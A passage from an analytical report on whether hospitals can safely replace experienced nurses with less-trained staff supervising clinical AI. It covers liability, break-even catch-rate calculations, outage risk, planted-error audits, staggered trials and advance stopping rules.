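The registered nurse has the most to lose professionally. The American Nurses Association said in a 2022 position statement on AI that nurses remain accountable for their practice even when a technology fails. Under its delegation guidelines, written with the National Council of State Boards of Nursing, the assistant is responsible for carrying out the task properly, but the nurse remains accountable for the patient and may not delegate clinical judgement. If the hospital's new staffing plan in effect requires the assistant to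 judge whether the score is right, the nurse may be unable to comply with both the plan and the guidelines, and should object in writing before the first shift.

A hospital is usually liable for its employees' negligence, and it can also be negligent in how it staffs a ward. In *Darling v. Charleston Community Memorial Hospital* (1965), an 18-year-old with a broken leg developed gangrene under a plaster cast and lost part of the leg. The Illinois Supreme Court upheld the verdict against the hospital, finding that the jury could reasonably have concluded that the nurses did not check his circulation often enough, and that skilled nurses would have recognised the danger and alerted someone. The case involved no AI, but a lawyer could make much the same argument against a hospital that replaced skilled nurses with assistants and a warning score, particularly if the hospital's own catch audit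 had shown which errors those nurses were catching.

Hospitals want suppliers to take more responsibility for their AI tools. The American Hospital Association has urged federal officials to keep trained clinicians involved where an algorithm may affect care, and to set standards for suppliers to monitor their tools after sale. Small hospitals have few people who could do that monitoring. The association's position does not settle how many clinicians should be involved or how much training they need, and any proposal to replace staff depends on both.

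A new European directive will make it easier for patients to claim against the maker of AI software. It treats software as a product, so the maker can be liable without proof of negligence, and it applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. The maker may argue in its defence that the hospital ignored its instructions. IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs* predicts that when a system causes harm, it will matter how closely the person overseeing it followed those instructions. If the instructions call for review by a nurse or doctor and the hospital gives the job to an assistant instead, the maker can use that defence.

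Putting a human in charge of the AI can also shift blame without making patients safer. Lazes and Clark say that nurses are liable for mistakes in AI-written notes. A less-trained person who signs off an AI's output may not be able to spot its errors, yet the signature will make it look as though someone checked. Before approving a replacement, a board should have the hospital's lawyers and insurer state in writing who is liable if the new staff accept a wrong output, and whether the supplier's contract makes the hospital pay.

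## Calculating the effect of a replacement and testing it

Laws and contracts can settle who answers for an error, but a board also needs to know whether more errors will reach patients. The basic sum is short:

Errors reaching patients = number of decisions × error rate × (1 − catch rate)

AI may lower the error rate while less-trained staff catch a smaller share of the errors that remain, so neither figure alone shows whether a replacement is safe. It is safe only if the rate of uncaught errors, which is the error rate multiplied by the share of errors missed, does not rise.

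### The break-even catch rate

The figures in this example are invented. Staff on a group of wards decide 10,000 times a year whether a patient is deteriorating. At first 5% of these decisions are wrong, and colleagues catch 80% of the 500 errors, so 100 reach patients. The hospital then brings in an AI that is wrong in 2% of cases, and replaces experienced nurses with less-trained staff who catch 40% of its errors. Of the AI's 200 errors, 120 reach patients, a fifth more than before, even though the AI makes less than half as many errors as the staff did.

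To keep the number at 100, the new staff would have to catch half of the AI's errors. The general rule is:

Break-even catch rate = 1 − (old error rate ÷ new error rate) × (1 − old catch rate)

Here that is 1 − (5% ÷ 2%) × 20%, or 50%. The assumed catch rate of 40% is not especially pessimistic, since very experienced radiologists caught only about 45% of the wrong AI suggestions in the mammogram experiment.

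| Arrangement, per 10,000 decisions | Errors made | Share caught | Errors reaching patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present staff, no AI | 500 | 80% | 100 |
| AI with less-trained staff | 200 | 40% | 120 |
| The same, at break-even | 200 | 50% | 100 |
| AI with present staff | 200 | 60% | 80 |
| Better AI with less-trained staff | 100 | 40% | 60 |

The last row is the best case for replacement. If the AI is wrong in only 1% of cases, it makes 100 errors, so patients are no worse off than before even if the new staff catch none of them. In the row where the present staff get the AI, the table assumes they would catch fewer of its errors than of each other's. They still let through a third fewer errors than the less-trained staff with the same AI.

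A hospital can estimate most of these figures itself. A catch audit and a review of records give a rough estimate of the current error and catch rates. The hospital can measure the AI's error rate on its own patients by running the AI for a few months with the output hidden from staff. The new staff's catch rate is the hardest to find and needs a separate test.

The formula also leaves out errors that staff add by overruling the AI when it is right. If they change 0.5% of its 9,800 correct decisions, they add 49 errors, which the hospital should also count.

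### Adding outages

Suppose the AI is unavailable for 2% of 10,000 decisions, or about a week a year. Staff who have come to rely on it get 15% of those 200 decisions wrong, and nobody catches the errors, so 30 reach patients. Of the other 9,800 decisions, 2% are wrong and 60% of those errors are missed, so about 118 more reach patients. The total is about 148, nearly 50% more than the 100 before the replacement. The break-even catch rate also rises, from 50% to 64%, because 30 of the 100 errors that the hospital can allow now happen during outages.

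The length of an outage makes a large difference. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed computers around the world. Tully, Rao and colleagues (2025), in *Patient Care Technology Disruptions Associated With the CrowdStrike Outage*, scanned the internet connections of 2,232 American hospitals and detected disruption at 759 of them. The affected services included heart monitoring and fetal monitors. By one of their measures, the median interruption lasted 5.1 hours. An outage of that length would add less than one error in the invented example.

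Cyberattacks can last much longer. *Resilience in the Face of Disruption* reports an average of more than 24 days for hospitals that have to use emergency procedures. If the AI were unavailable for 24 days, about 211 errors would reach patients that year. Most of the risk comes from rare, long failures, so a supplier's usual uptime is a poor guide to it.

### Severity, shared errors and falling catch rates

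The calculation gives a late blood pressure reading the same weight as a missed case of sepsis. If 10 of the original 100 errors were serious, and the same share of the later 120 are serious, serious errors rise from 10 to 12. If the AI makes mostly trivial errors and only 6 of the 120 are serious, patients are better off despite the higher total. A board should therefore calculate the change in serious errors separately.

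A single catch rate also doesn't show that some errors are harder to catch than others, and a person may miss the same cases the machine misses. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* (Sossavi, Tardy and colleagues, 2026), radiologists checked mammograms that an AI or another radiologist had already read and marked. The second reader missed the cancer in 13 of 316 readings (4%) when the first reader had found it, and in 32 of 52 (62%) when the first reader had missed it. If the two readers' misses had been unrelated, their overall miss rates of 14% and 12% would have produced about six joint misses instead of 32.

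Difficult images may not explain all of this, because the second readers could see the first reader's marks and may have relaxed where there were none. The same experiment was more encouraging about trust in AI. Second readers had about twice the odds of correcting a wrong opinion when it came from the AI rather than a colleague, although most of that difference came from removing false alarms. *A Systematic Review* of AI for finding lung nodules on chest X-rays describes another comparison, in which the AI missed 68 nodules that radiologists found and the radiologists missed 91 that the AI found. In 89 patients, neither found the nodules at first.

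In the invented example, the AI's 200 errors could be split evenly between hard cases, where the new staff catch 10% of errors, and easy cases, where they catch 70%. They would still catch 40% overall and miss 120. But a hospital that tested its staff only on the easy cases would measure a catch rate of 70%, predict 60 missed errors and approve the change.

Catch rates can also fall over time. New staff who start by catching 55% of the AI's errors let through 90 in the first year, leaving outages aside. If their catch rate drops by five percentage points a year as they get used to an AI that is nearly always right, they let through 100 in the second year and 110 in the third. The change would have looked safe in a six-month pilot. Nobody has measured such a decline on a ward, and a better AI could offset it. If the AI's error rate were 1.5%, staff who caught only 40% of its errors would still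 let through only 90 a year. A new version of the AI may also make different kinds of errors, so the hospital should measure the catch rate again after each major update.

### Why the death rate may not show the harm

Many boards would look at deaths to see whether a replacement had done harm. In the English study of daily staffing by Griffiths and colleagues, 5.1% of patients died within 30 days of admission. Suppose that a replacement raises the odds of death by 7%, the figure that Lasater and colleagues linked to a registered-nurse share ten points lower. The number of admissions needed to detect that rise follows in six steps:

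1. Turn the death rate into odds: 0.051 ÷ 0.949 = 0.0537.
2. Raise the odds by 7%: 0.0537 × 1.07 = 0.0575.
3. Turn them back into a rate: 0.0575 ÷ 1.0575 = 0.0544. Deaths rise from 5.1% to 5.44%, a difference of 0.34 percentage points.
4. Choose how much risk of a wrong conclusion to accept. Statisticians usually allow a 5% chance of a false alarm (a value of 1.96) and ask for 80% power, an 80% chance of detecting a real effect (a value of 0.842). The square of their sum is 7.85.
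5. Add up the random variation in the two rates: 0.051 × 0.949 + 0.0544 × 0.9456 = 0.0998.
6. Multiply the results of steps 4 and 5, and divide by the square of the difference: 7.85 × 0.0998 ÷ 0.0034², using the unrounded difference, gives about 69,000 admissions in each period.

*Statistical primer* sets out a slightly longer formula, which gives the same answer here.

The four trusts in the English study averaged about 31,000 admissions a year each. To detect the rise in deaths reliably, a trust of that size would need more than two years of data from before the change and more than two years from after it. If it compared one year with the next, it would have a 47% chance of detecting the rise, even though the rise would mean more than 100 extra deaths a year. An average ward in the study had fewer than 700 admissions a year and would need about a century of data for each period.

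Even these numbers are optimistic, because they depend on patients' outcomes being independent and on nothing else affecting deaths in the meantime. Hughes-Gooding, Baggio and colleagues (2026), in *Sample size requirements and intra-cluster correlations for stepped wedge cluster randomised trials*, allowed for the similarity of patients in the same unit. They calculated that a trial in 50 Australian and New Zealand intensive care units, with 81,400 admissions over 22 months, could reliably detect a change in mortality of 1.1 percentage points from a starting rate of 10.3%. A 7% rise in the odds of death would be a change of about 0.6 points, which such a trial could easily miss.

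Hospitals may not be checking whether staff catch fewer errors. In *Managing a “responsibility vacuum” in AI monitoring and governance in healthcare*, an interview study, a chief medical informatics officer recalls that about five years earlier nobody was monitoring AI after its launch, so the organisation settled for a check at least once a year. Another interviewee's organisation compares a tool's overall performance with its published figures, which would show whether the AI had got worse but not whether staff had stopped correcting it. *Real-World Implementation and Evaluation of AI-Driven Clinical Decision Support in Emergency Medicine* reviewed 20 studies and found only one that tested a tool in simulation before launch and two that evaluated a tool after deployment.

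The catch rate is much easier to measure. By the primer's formula, a hospital needs about 23 errors in each group to detect a difference between catch rates of 80% and 40%, and about 290 in each to detect a difference between 80% and 70%. A good AI could take years to make that many errors, so the hospital has to plant them.

### Planting errors

Airports already test security officers this way. A system called threat image projection inserts pictures of guns, knives and bombs into the X-ray images of 1% to 4% of passengers' bags, and records whether the officer notices. *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2025) analysed 1.2 million of these tests, taken by 728 officers at a European airport over four years. About 100 tests per officer gave a reliability of 0.7, meaning that 70% of the variation in scores reflected real differences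 between officers and the rest was chance. In covert tests, officers with better scores were more likely to stop people carrying real prohibited items through the checkpoint.

A reliability of 0.7 is enough to compare groups. For decisions about one person's job or training, Buser and colleagues recommend at least 0.8 and ideally more than 0.9. By their formula, reaching 0.8 would take about 170 tests and reaching 0.9 about 390. Few hospital staff could take that many. An assistant who checks 20 AI outputs a shift, 3% of them planted, would need 167 shifts to reach even 100 tests. The San Diego nurses who received fewer than two sepsis alerts a month would never reach 100. Hospitals should therefore use planted errors to compare teams, and use simulated cases where real alerts are rare.

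The test should be a surprise if possible, because a hospital that relies on an announced test may overestimate how many errors its staff catch in ordinary work. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don’t Find It Often, You Often Don’t Find It*, slipped 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without into the routine work of 14 radiologists over nine months. The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers, and none reported recognising a planted case. Six of them later read the same images in a test session, knowing they were in a study, and missed only 12%. Cancers were also far more common in the session, which probably kept the radiologists alert.

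Planting an AI error also requires attaching a wrong AI result to the case. Bernstein, Atalay and colleagues (2023), in *Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists*, gave six radiologists 90 chest X-rays and made the supposed AI result wrong in 12, with eight false alarms and four missed findings. A hospital could do the same with old patient records by changing a risk score or a line in a draft note, then mixing the altered records with correct ones. It should include both easy and hard cases and give the same set to the present and proposed staff.

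Nobody should plant a false result in a real patient's record, because a colleague might act on it. Evans and colleagues gave their cases invented names and kept the readings out of the official reports. They described the work as challenging because they had to build each false identity by hand. Reading 100 cases took about three hours, so a session of that length for 40 staff would take about 120 working hours, plus preparation.

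Staff may object as well. *Can Radiologists Learn From Airport Baggage Screening?* surveyed 153 mostly academic radiologists, a tenth of those invited. More disagreed (44%) than agreed (31%) that fictional patients were a good way to monitor performance. Most worried about losing time from clinical work (89%) and about disciplinary action (67%). Nearly all wanted radiologists to see their own results. A hospital would partly address these concerns by reporting only whole-team results to managers and showing individual results only to the person concerned.

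The main weakness of planted errors is that they can look planted. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022) asked 51 officers to rate 600 test images. After correcting for the mix of images, they found that 34% contained a visible fault or an implausible scene, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. Staff who learn to recognise planted errors will score well without getting better at catching real ones.

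Testing also changes the people who take the test. In an experiment described in *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), people supervising an AI that writes software resolved 27.8% of hidden defects in the first round and 51.4% in the second, apparently because they aimed their checks better, not because they checked more often. This is a reason to use planted errors for training. But a practised team will do better than an unpractised one, so the hospital should hold back some staff and some cases for later rounds.

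### Separating the AI from the staffing change

A hospital can separate the effect of the AI from the effect of replacing staff by running a stepped-wedge trial in which wards give the AI to their present staff first and change the staffing later. Comparing wards with and without the AI shows the effect of the tool, and comparing AI wards that keep their staff with AI wards that have the new team shows the effect of the replacement.

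To test the tool, a hospital can copy a British trial that *Systematic assessment of the medical utility of radiology and diagnostic Artificial Intelligence* (Novak, Vaz and colleagues, 2026) describes. Emergency departments and minor injury units in four trusts switch an AI for finding fractures on and off in alternate months, and each of three groups is randomly assigned to start with it on or off. The researchers aim for 45,000 patients and will count unnecessary follow-up visits and returns for missed fractures. They keep the software version fixed, and their analysis allows for habits that staff carry over from a month with the AI into a month without it.

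A hospital cannot dismiss and rehire nurses every other month, so a ward that changes its staffing has to keep the change. *Effect of Digital Early Warning Scores* shows that a staggered introduction is practical in ordinary hospitals. A trust moved 20 groups of wards from paper charts to a digital system, usually two weeks apart. Its managers chose the order for practical reasons. Doing the same in a staffing trial could bias the results, because managers might start with their strongest wards. Two weeks would also be too short for a new team to settle in, and three months is more realistic.

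Spreading the change over a year delays about half of that year's savings. Managers may also borrow experienced nurses from the waiting wards to help the new teams, which would worsen results on the comparison wards and make the replacement look better than it is. The trial plan should set the rosters of the waiting wards, and the hospital should publish any changes to them. With so few wards, the trial has to use the catch rate as its main result, and deaths and emergency transfers as a check for large harms.

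### Sessions without AI

Regular work without the AI keeps staff in practice and shows whether their unaided skill is slipping. In *Curriculum for safe and effective use of artificial intelligence in endoscopy* (Mori, Kopylov and colleagues, 2025), the European Society of Gastrointestinal Endoscopy advises measuring doctors' performance before, during and after the introduction of AI. It adds that a period without the AI might be needed to assess doctors' unaided ability, and that hospitals may consider withdrawing a tool that has unwanted effects. The advice rests on expert opinion because the panel found no prospective studies to draw on.

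*Flight rules for clinical AI* goes further and suggests a minimum quota of unaided cases, along with unannounced breaks from the AI. It also notes that Britain's screening programme for diabetic eye disease already regularly tests the people who grade its images, while few other clinicians are tested regularly after they qualify.

These sessions put some of the burden on patients, who lose the AI's help. The American College of Gastroenterology (2025) cites a review of 44 trials in which AI raised adenoma detection by eight percentage points. If doctors switched it off for one examination in ten, they would find adenomas in about eight fewer patients per 1,000.

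An easier method is to have staff record their own judgement before the AI's appears. Patients still get the AI's help, and the hospital gets a continuous record of unaided performance. But people who know that a second opinion is coming may look less carefully, so the hospital would still need some sessions with the AI switched off. It would need many of these, because detecting a fall of six percentage points in the adenoma detection rate, like the one in Poland, takes about 825 unaided examinations in each period.

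### Outage drills

Tully and colleagues cite research reporting that emergency procedures for computer failures are often poorly prepared and that their use is associated with more medical errors. A drill shows how staff cope and gives the hospital a measured error rate to replace the 15% assumed in the example.

A simulated failure that blanks the screen is an easy test, because everyone can see that something is wrong. *Artificial Intelligence in Cardiac Surgery and Surgical Training* recommends that simulations also include corrupted data, wrong prompts and disagreement between the algorithm and the surgeon's findings. On a simulated ward, trainers could freeze one patient's risk score on green while the vital signs get worse, and time how long someone takes to notice.

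European pilots must spend 48 hours in a simulator every three years, according to *Flight rules for clinical AI*. The same requirement for 100 nurses would take 1,600 hours a year, or about one full-time post. Most hospitals would probably require fewer hours. A two-hour drill with trainers standing by cannot reproduce the third week of a cyberattack, when staff are exhausted and the backlog is growing. The hospital also needs a list of people it can call in. It should not count on neighbouring hospitals for help, because a faulty update can affect many hospitals at once.

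### Keeping a core of experts

Drills and planted errors will show when less-trained staff need help, but an expert has to be there to give it. Once holidays and sickness are included, keeping one expert on duty at all hours takes at least five full-time posts, a large part of what a small unit might hope to save.

No study shows how large this core should be. Griffiths and colleagues found that a higher share of senior nurses was associated with slightly fewer deaths, but the link was no longer statistically significant when they also accounted for temporary staff and the seniority of assistants. Temporary nurses offset only about half of the harm from missing permanent nurses, so a hospital should not plan to hire its experts from an agency when something goes wrong.

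Each expert should keep some patients of their own to stay in practice, so the hospital needs more experts than it would for supervision alone.

### Deciding in advance when to reverse the change

Once managers have spent the savings, they have a strong motive to explain away a bad result. Before the first ward changes, the board should write down what result would stop or reverse the replacement and who will make that decision. Novak and colleagues plan an interim check for a rise in missed fractures while the AI is on, and a staffing change should have at least the same safeguard.

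In the invented example, with outages included, the new staff have to catch 64% of the AI's errors. The hospital could plant 100 errors on the first three wards and apply this rule:

| Errors caught out of 100 | 95% confidence interval | Action |
|---|---|---|
| 75 or more | 65% or higher at the lower end | Move on to the next wards |
| 55 to 74 | Includes 64% | Pause and plant more errors |
| 54 or fewer | 64% or lower at the upper end | Restore the previous staffing |

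The rule is slow to pass safe teams. A safe team with a true catch rate of 70% has only about a one-in-six chance of reaching 75 at the first attempt. With 400 planted errors, the pass mark would drop to about 70%, but the test would cost four times as much. Repeated testing also gives an unsafe team more chances to pass by luck, so the rule should limit the number of attempts. A single death or serious injury should lead to an immediate review, whatever the catch rate.

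The reversal also has to be possible. If the experienced nurses have left and the hospital has abolished their posts, it cannot act on a stopping rule. The hospital can keep those posts open until the last wards have passed, and move the nurses to other wards in the meantime. For several months, it then pays for more staff than it needs. Some of the nurses may still resign once they hear of the plan, and no rule can prevent that.

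### What a delay costs

All this testing takes a year or more, and a tool that works could be helping patients during that time. In the CONCERN trial, one fewer patient died for every 250 on the units that had the score. If another tool worked as well, a hospital with 10,000 similar stays a year would have about 40 more deaths if it waited a year to use it. Reaching certainty could take much longer. The American College of Gastroenterology reports that even after the 44 colonoscopy trials, an American guideline panel made no recommendation on AI, because the evidence on outcomes that matter to patients was of very low certainty.

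The hospital can avoid most of this loss by giving the tool to its present staff as soon as the tool passes basic checks, and delaying only the staffing cut. The delay then costs mainly money. If the better AI in the example lets through 60 errors with less-trained staff, and experienced staff do at least as well with it, delaying the replacement by a year leaves patients no worse off.

A hospital that cannot recruit experienced nurses has none to give the tool to, and a year of testing first could do more harm than an imperfect replacement. The hospital could start immediately with the new team, plant test errors from the first month, and restrict the ward to lower-risk patients until it has the results.
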